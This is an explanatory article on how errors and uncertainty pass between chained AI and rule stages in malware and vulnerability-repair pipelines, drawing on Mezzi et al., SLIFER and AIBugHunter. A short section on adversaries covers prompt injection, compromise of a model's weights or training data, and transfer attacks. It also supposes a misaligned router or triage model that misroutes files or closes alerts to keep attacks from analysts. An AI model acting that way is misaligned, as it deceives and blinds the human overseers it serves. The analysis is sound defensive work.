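# How attackers exploit error and uncertainty passed between AI stages in security tools

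## How security tools chain models together and how errors travel

A security pipeline is a chain of rule sets, machine-learning models and people used together to decide whether a file, a message or an alert is dangerous. Each link, or stage, receives the output of an earlier stage, and its own output determines what the next one receives or does. Mail providers, antivirus companies and corporate security teams chain their tools largely to save money and time. VirusTotal, which runs uploaded files through more than 70 antivirus engines, receives over two million samples a day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) estimates that even in large operations, human analysts closely read fewer than 1% of new files. So the stages that take the least money and time run first and settle the easy cases, and the more expensive ones handle what remains.

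When security tools chain models together, mistakes in an earlier stage pass to later ones, often with no sign that the earlier output was uncertain. An attacker may therefore need to cause only one wrong output early on, if the later stages treat it as correct.

### One attachment, five stages

Suppose an attacker emails a company a small malicious program disguised as an invoice viewer. The five stages below come from different products. Their order roughly follows Microsoft's description of its Office 365 mail filter, which looks for known malware and checks the file type before it uses machine-learning models and a sandbox (an isolated machine that opens the attachment and records what happens).

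The first stage, signature matching, compares the file with records of known malware and outputs "match" or "no match". A close variant of known malware and a harmless photograph can both produce "no match", so the output doesn't show that the variant resembles a known threat.

The next stage is a router, which gives no verdict but decides which later stage will examine the file. Google's *Magika*, which routes Gmail files to scanners, outputs a file type and a score but not the runner-up types. Its command-line version prints the score only on request. If the type is wrong, the file goes to a scanner built for a different type.

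The specialised detector is a classifier trained on one kind of file. It reduces the file to a set of measurements, computes a score between 0 and 1, and compares that score with a threshold to reach a verdict. In the simplest design, it passes on only the verdict, not the score or the measurements.

A language model then writes a summary. Whole programs are often too long for a model to read, so VirusTotal's tool, Code Insight, first prunes them to entry points, key imports and exports, relevant text strings and summaries of selected functions. The model receives only that extract and passes on a paragraph of prose with a verdict. On 18 October 2025 the company ran 9,981 new Apple programs through it. At least one antivirus engine flagged 67 of them, and the model flagged 164. Thirty of the antivirus detections were false alarms, which Microsoft later corrected. The model described the behaviour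 of a legitimate component of a programming tool accurately but labelled it malicious. A later stage that read only the verdict would have inherited that error, which the prose might have exposed. Quintero and colleagues give no recall figure for the model. Computing one would have been impractical, because it would have required establishing whether each of the more than 9,700 unflagged files was malicious.

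The last stage is the queue of alerts that human analysts review, and a model may filter this queue too. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the rest open for an analyst, with a written explanation for each. Analysts can look up the closed alerts, but their working queue contains the open ones. Some mistakes can still be reversed at this point, since Microsoft's mail filter can remove a message from mailboxes after delivery if later evidence indicates that it should have been blocked.

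### Measuring a single stage

A few standard measures describe how well a stage performs. Suppose 10,000 attachments arrive and 100 are malicious. The prevalence, or share of malicious items, is 1%. A detector flags 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%, and the 10 it passes as harmless are false negatives. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless files, so its false positive rate is 1%.

More than half of the 189 files this detector flags are harmless, because malware is rare in the mail stream. On a test set that was half malware, the same detector would flag 4,500 malicious files and only 50 harmless ones. Each stage in a pipeline also changes the prevalence of malware for the next. After this detector, about 48% of the flagged files are malicious, compared with 0.1% of the files it let through. A second stage that works on either group receives a different mix of files from the original mail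 stream, with the easy cases already removed, so a recall measured on ordinary mail may not hold there.

Calibration is how closely a detector's scores match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated detector gives 200 files a score of 0.7, about 140 of them should turn out to be malicious. Abstention means that a stage gives no verdict, usually so that another stage or a person can decide. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes the spam filter SpamBayes, which compares each message's score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure. With thresholds at 0.2 and 0.8, a message that scores 0.5 is labeled unsure. The router Magika also abstains when it falls back to a generic label such as "unknown binary data".

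When a model abstains, a person or a rule still has to make the decision. If 300 of the 10,000 attachments are marked unsure, someone has to open those 300 files, or the operator needs a rule for the ones nobody opens. A pipeline fails open if it lets unreviewed files through and fails closed if it holds them back.

### Error and uncertainty

An error is a wrong output. Uncertainty is how far an output can be trusted, whether or not it is right. One often occurs without the other. For example, a detector can correctly flag a file that scored barely above the threshold and wrongly flag one that scored near 1.

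Applying a threshold can hide a detector's uncertainty from the next stage. Suppose a well-calibrated detector gives 1,000 files a score of 0.4, so about 400 of them are malicious. With a threshold of 0.5, all 1,000 are labelled "clean", just like a file with a score of 0.01. If the next stage receives only the label, it cannot distinguish files that scored 0.4 from files that scored 0.01. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern about how the field reports performance. They write that publications usually give a single number for a model's recall or ignore the uncertainty altogether, which leaves people building pipelines from these models without a range to work with.

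*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty propagation as the passing of an uncertainty signal from one component to another, with a change in its form, user or purpose on the way. The paper distinguishes this from estimating uncertainty, correcting the estimate against outcomes (calibration) and explaining it to a person. According to the paper, human oversight at the end cannot restore a signal that the system lost at an earlier interface. That seems right for the signal itself, but a later stage can produce a new estimate by running another analysis if it has the original file and not just a label or summary.

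Passing the score along helps only if it reflects how likely the verdict is to be right. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) compared ways to decide which of a malware classifier's verdicts to accept when files differ from its training data, as new malware does more or less by definition. Selecting verdicts by the classifier's plain probabilities tended to let through more wrong ones than selecting by richer measures of uncertainty.

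Uncertainty also accumulates along a chain. If three stages must all be right and each is independently right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of items. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses this figure to motivate conformal methods, which set thresholds to guarantee a chosen error rate.

Mistakes can become harder to detect as they pass through a chain, which the multiplication does not account for. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this without an adversary, using a chain of four language-model stages that wrote financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first stage's output. Each later stage received only the previous stage's text, without scores or source documents. GPT-4o, checking the output without access to the true figures, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. By then, a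 wrong cost figure might have become a growth rate and then a confident sentence about supply chains.

In the same experiment, 16.2% of the errors survived when an automatic check ran after every handoff, compared with 58.4% when it ran only once, at the end. But the check had reference figures to compare against, which a pipeline doesn't have when it faces previously unseen malware. The decline in visibility therefore probably carries over to security tools better than the benefit of checking after every handoff does.

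### When two detectors miss the same files

A second detector can make up for an unreliable first one only if it catches malware that the first misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of malware, and a tool blocks a file if either flags it. Of 1,000 malicious files, the first detector misses 100. If the second detector's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the malware escapes both. If both detectors miss the same files, all 100 escape. Each detector has a recall of 90% in both cases, so testing either one alone can't show which case applies.

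Most real pairs of detectors fall somewhere between independent and identical misses. If each detector misses a share *m* of attacks, the share that gets past both is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses, 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

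The rule for combining two detectors' verdicts also affects error rates. Blocking when either detector flags something roughly doubles a 1% false positive rate. Blocking only when both agree removes nearly all false alarms, but recall falls to 81% if the misses are independent. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested both rules on pairs of tools that scan JavaScript packages. The best pair under the either-flag rule reached 97.24% recall, and the best pair under the both-must-agree rule reached 98.48% precision. Pairs that used different methods did better than pairs that used similar ones, though the benefit depended on the tools making different errors, and a difference in method was only a proxy for that.

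Detectors' errors can be strongly correlated even when no one is attacking them. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) ran four detectors on Windows programs. All four were right on 73% of the files and all four were wrong on 0.65%. If four equally accurate, independent detectors were all right on 73% of files, each would err on about 7.6%, and all four would err together on roughly 0.003%. The measured overlap is about 200 times that.

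Commercial antivirus engines can make the same errors because many of them share components. *MalDICT* (2023) reports that 11 products in its data use BitDefender's engine to some degree, and lists common ownership and the copying of other products' results as further causes. Despite this, a popular way to label malware is to count how many engines flag a file. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) objects that this treats every engine as independent.

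Language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often when wrong. This figure applies only loosely to security. A verdict of malicious or clean has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree, and the relevant measure is how often models are wrong on the same items.

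Voting experiments address that question more directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites better results for software, where combining different models reduced failures, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models failed independently.

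All these figures describe ordinary inputs, but an attacker can test variants of their malware and send the one that gets through. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, points out that a detector may catch 99% of malware and still fail completely against a file made to deceive it. An input that fools one model will also often fool others trained for the same task. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which the attacker prepares a file on a model they own and uses it against one they cannot inspect. With the two detectors, the attacker is trying to make a file that both miss. The chance that both miss it can exceed 10%, because that was the miss rate for malware in general, not for the attacker's file.

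### History: from spam filters to malware classifiers

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evasion to work on email spam in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to a spam message could get it past a simple statistical filter and leave it readable. From 2005, spammers sent their text as images, which text filters could not read. Filter makers added a stage that extracted the text, and spammers then made images that were hard to extract text from. This was already an attack on a pipeline, because the extraction stage it targeted did not itself classify messages as spam. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks by whether they happen while a model is learning or after it is in use. Researchers also attacked the learning process, showing that an outsider whose messages entered SpamBayes's training data could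 make it treat legitimate mail as spam.

Such attacks drew wider attention in 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could mislead deep neural networks. Malware classifiers were also a target by then, and *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) covers work from 2013 to 2021 on Windows, Android and PDF malware. Attacking these classifiers is harder than attacking image classifiers, because the altered file must still run and do its damage. Researchers nevertheless evaded a highly accurate commercial antivirus engine after reverse-engineering it. Defences had a poor record in those years. Hoffman recounts that in February 2020 one group defeated 13 published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them), all of which their inventors had tested against attack. Most of these studies tested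 attacks on a single classifier with one verdict, so it is unclear how much of their findings applies to a chain of models.

### Three kinds of adversary

Biggio and Roli divide attackers into those who can change only the items a model examines and those who can also change its training data. A pipeline needs more categories, because an adversary may fully control a stage or may itself be one of the stages.

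An outsider who controls only the input file or message can send an adversarial example or try prompt injection, which means placing text in the input that a language model treats as an instruction. They can reach later stages only through what earlier stages pass on, so the attempt fails if pruning removes the part of the file meant to mislead the summary model.

An outsider has more options after compromising a model in the chain, which means changing its training data, weights or surrounding software. Hoffman warned in 2021 that rival states would try to corrupt defensive models during development. Suppose that one of the two detectors above now passes all of the attacker's files. Under the either-flag rule, only the other detector can catch them, and the share that escapes rises from 1% to 10% without any special effort to disguise the files. Under the rule that both must agree, all of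 the files escape.

A misaligned model, one that pursues something other than what its operators intend, can cause harm without an outside attacker. It has access to whatever its stage receives, and its outputs are already in the form the next stage expects. How much harm it could do depends heavily on its position in the chain. Under the either-flag rule, a misaligned detector can withhold its own flag but cannot remove the other detector's. A misaligned router can send a file to a scanner that will find nothing, and a triage model with the power to close alerts can keep an attack out of the analysts' queue.

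## A pipeline that finds, repairs and rechecks vulnerable code

Some security pipelines used in software development also repair what they find. One tool looks for vulnerable code (code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit), another rewrites it, and a final check tests whether the repair worked. In their 2024 preprint, Mezzi and colleagues modeled such a pipeline mathematically to estimate how many vulnerabilities it would remove, accounting for mistakes at every stage. A revised version, *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI‐augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The core formulas are the same in both, but the data and several results differ.

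Part of the motive was that later researchers had found the results of two earlier studies, neither of which involved AI, to be largely incorrect. One study looked at vulnerable Java libraries, and the other looked at whether Android apps could update their libraries automatically. According to Mezzi and colleagues, both went wrong because an automated tool with some error rate had processed more material than anyone could check by hand, and nobody reported how uncertain the output was. They expect AI stages to make this problem more common.

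### The detector, the fixer and the recheck

The detector is a classifier that labels each piece of code vulnerable or harmless. Code labeled vulnerable goes to the fixer, which tries to rewrite it. The recheck then tests whether the vulnerability is gone from the rewritten code. In the model, the detector and the recheck are the same classifier, run twice with the same recall.

Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic. The first is that harmless code sent to the fixer by mistake comes back harmless. In the preprint, precision (the share of flagged items that are truly vulnerable) averages 0.71 and recall averages 0.74. A detector with those figures would flag 74 of 100 vulnerable functions, along with about 30 harmless ones. If the fixer introduced a flaw into one in ten of those harmless functions, the pipeline would add three vulnerabilities that are left out of the model.

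The other assumption is that the classifier can recheck repaired code as accurately as it judges code that was sound from the start. In practice, a fixer may write patterns absent from the classifier's training data, particularly if the two tools were trained on different data. Mezzi and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications and plan to relax them.

### Following 100 vulnerable functions

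Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerable functions, the classifier's recall is 0.74, and the fixer succeeds on half of the vulnerable code it receives. The classifier flags 74 functions and misses 26. The fixer repairs 37 of the 74. The recheck flags 74% of the 37 failed repairs, about 27.4 on average, and passes the remaining 9.6 as repaired.

| What happened to the function | Number | Still vulnerable? |
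|---|---|---|
| Flagged and repaired | 37 | No |
| Repair failed, recheck flagged it | 27.4 | Yes |
| Repair failed, recheck passed it | 9.6 | Yes |
| Detector never flagged it | 26 | Yes |

If the detector has recall *R* and the fixer repairs a share *F* of the vulnerable code it receives, the whole system repairs a share *F* × *R* of all the vulnerable code. Here *F* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.74, so the system's fix rate is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. This is lower than the fixer's own rate because the fixer never receives the functions that the detector missed.

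The prevalence of vulnerable code falls from *P* to (1 − *F* × *R*) × *P*. If the 100 functions came from a program of 1,000, prevalence drops from 10% to 6.3%.

False negatives come from two places. The detector misses a share (1 − *R*) of the vulnerable code. The recheck misses the same share of the failed repairs, which make up (1 − *F*) × *R* of the vulnerable code. Added together, the false negatives of the whole system are

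[1 + (1 − *F*) × *R*] × the detector's false negatives.

With these numbers the bracket equals 1.37, and 1.37 × 26 gives 35.6, the sum of the last two rows in the table.

The recheck is an improvement on trusting the fixer outright. An operator who assumed every repair had worked would be unaware of all 63 remaining vulnerabilities, and the recheck reduces that number to 35.6. But a ratio above 1 means the operator is still unaware of more vulnerabilities than if the pipeline had stopped after detection. The detector had correctly flagged the 9.6 functions that pass the recheck while still vulnerable, so sending them for repair left the operator wrongly believing they were safe.

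The recheck also doesn't change the system's fix rate, because the model has no step that sends a failed repair back for another attempt. It produces a list of about 27 functions that somebody still has to deal with.

An operator sees 74 flagged functions and, if the recheck recognises every good repair, 46.6 of them cleared, which looks like a success rate of 63%. The true rate is 50% of the flagged functions and 37% of all the vulnerable ones. Ordinary use will not expose the gap. Mezzi and colleagues quote a practitioner from a survey of 89 people who work with automated security testing: "no one ever reports about false negatives".

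One of the paper's results is that the recall of the whole system, meaning the share of the remaining vulnerable code that the recheck flags, is lower than the classifier's own recall. In the example it is 27.4 out of 63, or 43%. With a perfect fixer it would be zero, because the fixer would repair everything the detector flags and leave only the vulnerabilities the detector missed. A low recall at the end of such a pipeline may therefore mean that the fixer is very good, so system recall would be a poor figure for comparing two products.

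### Whether better recall means more false negatives

Mezzi and colleagues also conclude from the formula in their preprint that the system's false negatives increase as the detector's recall increases, a result they call surprising. They explain that a detector with higher recall sends more vulnerable code to the fixer, which is imperfect and so produces more failed repairs that the recheck can miss.

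Their own formula contradicts this. With a fix rate of 0.5 and 100 vulnerable functions, it gives:

| Recall | Missed by the detector | Missed by the recheck | Total missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 | 10.5 | 80.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.74 | 26 | 9.6 | 35.6 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 1.45 |

Although the ratio rises with recall, the system misses less vulnerable code overall. Multiplying out the formula shows that the share it misses is 1 − *F* × *R* − (1 − *F*) × *R*². This share always falls as recall rises, because both subtracted terms grow.

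The explanation about failed repairs is partly right. Misses at the recheck increase up to a recall of 0.5, but the detector's own misses fall faster over the same range. Above 0.5, both decline.

The error matters because someone choosing a detector could read the remark as a reason to prefer a less sensitive one. The journal version repeats the remark and its explanation unchanged. The other half of the statement is correct. Unless the fixer is perfect, the system has more false negatives than the detector alone, except in the trivial case of a classifier that misses nothing.

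### Where the recall figures come from

A recall of 0.74 is an average, and real detectors vary widely around it. To measure this variation, the researchers searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, and examined the 200 most relevant of 548 results. Of these, 142 used AI to find vulnerabilities or locate faults.

The preprint took 2,328 recall values from 115 of those publications. They ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. For the journal version, Mezzi and colleagues excluded values that a publication had copied from earlier work, and ended with 2,227 values from 116 publications. The range became 0.06 to 1.00 and the mean 0.75. The journal version also reports that a quarter of the values are at or below 0.62, half at or below 0.80, and three quarters at or below 0.92.

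The range starts at 0.06 because the researchers discarded any value three or more standard deviations from the mean. A perfect recall of 1.00 is just over one standard deviation above the mean, so the rule could remove only very low values. Some detectors therefore had recall below 0.06 in published tests, and the model leaves them out.

False alarms get much less attention in this literature. Only 14 of the 116 publications gave a false positive rate. This is one reason why the model's main results cover only recall, and why the model is of little use for estimating how much harmless code a real pipeline would rewrite.

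### Probability boxes

The usual way to carry an uncertain number through a calculation is to choose a probability distribution for it, run the calculation on many values drawn at random from that distribution, and look at the spread of the results. But the distribution's shape is often a guess. A probability box, or p-box, avoids the guess by covering every distribution that fits a few known facts, such as the minimum, the maximum and the mean.

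The journal's figures give a small example. Recall runs from 0.06 to 1.00 with a mean of 0.75. The share of detectors with a recall of 0.5 or less could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It could be 0% because every detector could have a recall of exactly 0.75. It could be 50% if half of them scored 0.5 and the other half 1.00, since the mean would still be 0.75. If more than half were at or below 0.5, the mean would be below 0.75 even if all the others scored 1.00. Repeating this calculation for every possible recall gives a lower curve and an upper curve, and the p-box is the region between them.

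*Probability bound analysis* (Iskandar, 2021) sets out the formulas that Mezzi and colleagues use. Its setting is health economics, where analysts often know a quantity's average and range but not its distribution. Extra facts narrow the box, so adding the standard deviation of the recall values, which the journal gives as 0.21, lowers the 50% in the example to about 41%.

To propagate the box through the pipeline, the simulation picks a probability level and takes the lowest and highest recall that the two curves allow at that level. It then runs the detector, the fixer and the recheck with each of those values. The journal version did this for 202 pairs of recall values on 100,000 imaginary pieces of code. Each result is an interval. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a European Food Safety Authority document, describes the method as deducing a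 bound on a combined uncertainty from bounds on the individual ones.

### What the simulation found

In both versions, the main result is that a fixer with a nominal fix rate of 0.50 gives the whole system a fix rate between 0.03 and 0.50. Other results changed between the versions, and checking them against the formulas shows which to rely on.

| Result at a nominal fix rate of 0.50 | Preprint | Journal version | Formula, for recall of 0.06 to 1.00 |
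|---|---|---|---|
| System fix rate | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.50 |
| Share of vulnerabilities remaining | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Ratio of system to detector false negatives | 1.37 to 1.38 | 1.00 to 1.03 | 1.03 to 1.50 |

The preprint's figures for remaining vulnerabilities are inconsistent with its fix rates. A system that repairs 3% of the vulnerable code leaves 97% of it vulnerable, but the preprint reports 67%. The journal version corrects this.

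The reverse happened with the false-negative ratio. The preprint's narrow interval matches the formula at average recall, so it is a fair central estimate but doesn't show the range. The journal's upper limit of 1.03 matches the formula for the worst detector, which has a recall of 0.06, and should have been the lower limit. Its lower limit of 1.00 probably comes from perfect recall, where the detector misses nothing and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The journal concludes from these figures that the ratio is less uncertain than the fix rate, but by the formula, the two intervals are equally wide at a fix rate of 0.50.

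The interval from 0.03 to 0.50 is correct but gives a prospective user very little information. Its ends are the nominal fix rate multiplied by the worst and best recall in the data (0.5 × 0.06 and 0.5 × 1.00). Computing them doesn't require a p-box, and the mean, which shapes the box, does not affect them.

The spread of the recall values is more informative. Multiplying the journal's quartiles by 0.5 gives system fix rates of 0.31, 0.40 and 0.46. Half of the published recall values would therefore give a fix rate between 0.31 and 0.46, and a quarter would give 0.31 or lower. The stated reason for using a p-box is that recall data are scarce, which is a little hard to accept when more than 2,000 values are available. A better reason would be that these values come from research test sets, often with several from one publication, and may not represent the detector that a particular company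 installs.

A second simulation, found only in the journal version, let the prevalence of vulnerable code differ between the test data and the data met in use. The researchers also assumed a minimum recall and a minimum specificity (the share of harmless code the classifier correctly leaves alone). With both minimums at 0.70 and a nominal fix rate of 0.90, the lower limit on the system's fix rate was 0.63 under constant prevalence and 0.446 under shifting prevalence. With both minimums at 0.50, shifting prevalence reduced the lower limit from 0.45 to zero.

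These results are harder to interpret. The formula *F* × *R* does not include prevalence, so a change in prevalence alone should not change the fix rate. Either the detector's recall also changes, which is plausible on unfamiliar code, or the drop comes from how the simulation recalculates the counts. One entry also goes in the opposite direction. With minimums of 0.90, a fixer with a nominal rate of 0.50 reaches a system rate of up to 0.614, which is more than the fixer can deliver by itself. The general warning that a pipeline may do worse on code unlike its test data is sensible, but the exact numbers deserve less confidence.

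### AIBugHunter and the missing 123

Both versions apply the model to AIBugHunter, an open-source tool for C and C++ code. *AI for DevSecOps* (2024), a survey of AI in secure software development, describes it as an extension for the code editor VS Code that points out vulnerable lines, explains the type of flaw, estimates its severity and suggests a repair. It reportedly cuts the time these tasks take from 10–15 minutes to 3–4. AIBugHunter combines two existing systems, LineVul for detection and VulRepair for repair. Its developers evaluated the two separately but not together, which makes it a good example of the problem.

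Mezzi and colleagues start from a test set of 879 vulnerable code samples. LineVul's published recall is 0.86, so it would flag 756 of them. VulRepair's published accuracy is 0.44, so it would fix 333 of those. Mezzi and colleagues report that the pipeline fails to correct 423 vulnerabilities (756 minus 333), but this leaves out the 123 samples that LineVul never flagged. Including those, 546 of the 879 samples, or 62%, would remain vulnerable.

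Leaving them out makes the tool look better than it is. The paper describes a drop of an entire order of magnitude from a "starting point estimate" of 0.44 to a simulated worst case of 0.03, but 0.44 is the accuracy of the fixer alone. The system's point estimate is 333 out of 879, or 0.38. The drop from 0.44 to 0.38 comes from chaining the two tools and can be calculated without uncertainty analysis. The much larger drop from 0.38 to 0.03 comes from replacing LineVul's own recall with that of the worst detector in the literature. That substitution would be reasonable if nothing were known about LineVul, but it is harsh for a tool with a published result of 0.86.

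The upper end of the simulated range is also too high. Both versions give it as 0.47, but even with a perfect detector the system could not exceed the fixer's 0.44.

This calculation includes no recheck for AIBugHunter. A recheck with LineVul's recall would flag about 364 of the 423 failed repairs and pass the other 59. Adding those 59 to the detector's 123 misses would give a total of 182, about 1.48 times the detector's misses alone.

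All of these figures multiply one published number by another, which assumes that VulRepair does equally well on what LineVul flags and on what it misses. That may not hold, since flaws that are easy to spot may also be easy to repair. If VulRepair can repair 44% of all 879 samples, about 387, LineVul could flag anywhere from 264 to all 387 of them. The system's fix rate would then lie between 0.30 and 0.44. That range rests on the tools' own published results and seems to describe AIBugHunter more fairly than 0.03 to 0.47. Only a test of the assembled tool could narrow it further.

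The preprint includes another case study, dropped from the journal version, of 16 repair tools that other researchers tested on 395 known bugs in Java programs. The most precise tool, ACS, produced 22 patches, of which 16 (72.7%) were correct. Mezzi and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 87% for that figure. For Nopol, with one correct patch out of 31, the interval ran from 0% to 18%. They present the intervals as allowing for mistakes in manual checking, but a confidence interval of this kind reflects the small number of patches, not errors in judging them. The example does show that a figure like 72.7% can rest on very few patches. As with the missing 123, the percentage also leaves out the bugs for which the tool produced no patch. ACS's 16 correct patches amount to about 4% of the 395 bugs.

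The advice Mezzi and colleagues give regulators follows more from the AIBugHunter case than from the simulation. They use the example of aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to assess each AI-based system or subsystem for safety. They want explicit guidance that the assembled system also needs its own assessment, including of how uncertainty in one component affects the next.

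### An attacker and a classifier that repeats its mistakes

This model assumes that nobody is trying to keep a vulnerability in the code. Its recall values are averages, which are a poor guide to a deliberate attack, as they are with malware. Suppose someone contributes code to a shared project with flaws of a kind for which the detector's recall is only 0.10. Out of 100 such flaws, the detector misses 90, and with a fix rate of 0.5 the pipeline repairs 5. Raising the fix rate to 100% would repair only 5 more. An attacker therefore gains the most by deceiving the detector, because code that gets past it never reaches the fixer or the recheck.

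The p-box doesn't protect against this either, because its lower limit of 0.06 is the worst surviving result from published tests, and an attacker may well find code on which recall is lower.

The other omission would matter even without an attacker. The model runs the same classifier twice but treats the two results for a function as independent, so each failed repair has a 26% chance of passing the recheck. But the classifier has already flagged all of these functions once. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it will flag any function the fixer returns unchanged, and the recheck will miss none of them. If instead a function has two flaws, only one of which the classifier can detect, and the fixer removes only that one, the recheck will almost certainly pass the function even though it is still vulnerable.

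How often each of these happens has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the recall figure. A report for Sandia National Laboratories on dependence in probabilistic models covers ways to set bounds when such information is incomplete. With the simplest bound, the recheck could pass anywhere from none to all of the 37 failed repairs among the 100 functions. Total false negatives would then be between 26 and 63, compared with the model's 35.6. Rechecking with a different classifier that has other blind spots might catch the second flaw.

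## A sequential malware detector and the files it cannot analyse

The model of the repair pipeline assumes that every stage returns an answer. Malware detectors sometimes return none, because a damaged or unusual file can crash the software that measures or runs it. *A Survey on Cross-Architectural IoT Malware Threat Hunting* (2023) reports that many tools for extracting measurements from files fail on some of them, and that researchers generally leave those files out of their results. A product can't leave them out, because its users need to know whether each file is safe to open.

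Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, measured what happens to such files in a pipeline for Windows programs. They built the pipeline, also called SLIFER, from public components to resemble commercial products, whose designs are mostly secret. The system is now outdated, since its signatures are from November 2023 or earlier and its two static models, which examine a file without running it, were trained on files collected up to 2018.

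### Four stages, cheapest first

SLIFER stops examining a file as soon as one stage raises an alarm. It first compares the file with about 2,700 publicly available signatures. If none matches, the file goes to MalConv, a neural network that reads up to the first megabyte of raw bytes, and then to a decision-tree model that uses features such as the functions the program imports. If neither model raises an alarm, an emulator that imitates parts of Windows runs the program and records its requests to the operating system. A third model, Nebula, classifies that record.

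| Stage | Seconds per malicious file | Seconds per harmless file | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.9% |
| MalConv | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.74 | 4.8% |
| Decision-tree model | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Emulation and Nebula | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.8% |
| Whole pipeline | 0.20 | 6.3 | 0.89 | 6.4% |

The recall and false positive rates come from the newer of two datasets, which has 17,500 malicious and 10,000 harmless programs from April 2022. The older dataset has about 5,000 malicious programs from before 2018 and 3,400 harmless ones.

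Running the faster stages first saves time on malware, most of which triggers an alarm before emulation. A harmless file should trigger no alarm, so it has to go through all four stages. If 1% of incoming files are malicious, the average time per file is about 6.2 seconds, and stopping early saves almost no time. In Ponte and colleagues' measurements, harmless files took about twice as long on average as they would with emulation alone, although times varied widely from file to file. Ponte and colleagues nevertheless call the pipeline's overhead negligible.

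A pipeline that stops at the first alarm applies the either-flag rule to four detectors instead of two. The four false positive rates in the table add up to 6.8%, close to the pipeline's 6.4%, so the stages rarely raise false alarms on the same files. Their misses overlap much more. If the misses were independent, only 2.5% of the malware would get past all four stages, but 11% did.

Ponte and colleagues conclude that SLIFER outperforms single models. Whether an operator would agree depends on how much trouble false alarms cause. On the older dataset, the decision-tree model alone had a recall of 0.91 and a false positive rate of 0.4%. SLIFER raised recall to 0.94, but its false positive rate was 4.1%, about ten times as high.

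### Setting the thresholds together

A model's best threshold can change when the model becomes part of a chain. In SLIFER, later stages cannot overturn an alarm, but they can catch malware that an earlier stage misses. An early model that raises many false alarms should therefore have a high threshold, so that doubtful files pass to the better models after it.

Ponte and colleagues tried 28 thresholds between 0.44 and 0.98 for each of the three models, or 21,952 combinations. They scored each combination on half of the files by F1, which combines precision and recall, and tested the best one on the other half. In that combination, MalConv's threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.76, as expected from the reasoning above. The decision-tree model's fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and Nebula's from 0.97 to 0.70.

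The gain was small. On the newer dataset, recall rose from 0.89 to 0.92 and the false positive rate fell from 6.4% to 6.1%. On the older one, recall stayed at 0.94 and the false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 5.2%. The search may have stopped too soon, since 0.44 was the lowest value tested.

The best thresholds also depend on how common malware is. About 63% of the files in the search were malicious, so false alarms lowered F1 much less than they would in ordinary mail. If 100 of 10,000 attachments were malicious, the tuned pipeline would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 600 harmless files. An operator with such traffic would probably want much higher thresholds.

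### Two policies for a file without a verdict

The signatures and MalConv work on raw bytes and never failed in these tests. The decision-tree model failed on 5.4% of the older dataset and 0.04% of the newer one. Ponte and colleagues report failure rates of 39% and 45% for the emulation model alone, and 19% and 20% for the whole pipeline.

When a stage fails, SLIFER sends the file to the next one. Some files reach the end with no alarm and a failed analysis, and the operator needs a rule for them. Ponte and colleagues computed the results under both possible rules:

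| | Older dataset | Newer dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if failures pass as harmless (fail open) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Recall if failures count as malware (fail closed) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| False positive rate if failures pass | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| False positive rate if failures count as malware | 38% | 26% |

They recommend letting the files pass. Failing closed, which means blocking them, would catch somewhat more malware, but a tool that blocks a quarter or more of all harmless programs would be unusable for most purposes. Based on the newer dataset's figures, if 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, failing closed would stop 7 more malicious files and block about 1,940 more harmless ones. Based on the older dataset's figures, it would stop 3 more malicious files and block about 3,360 more harmless ones.

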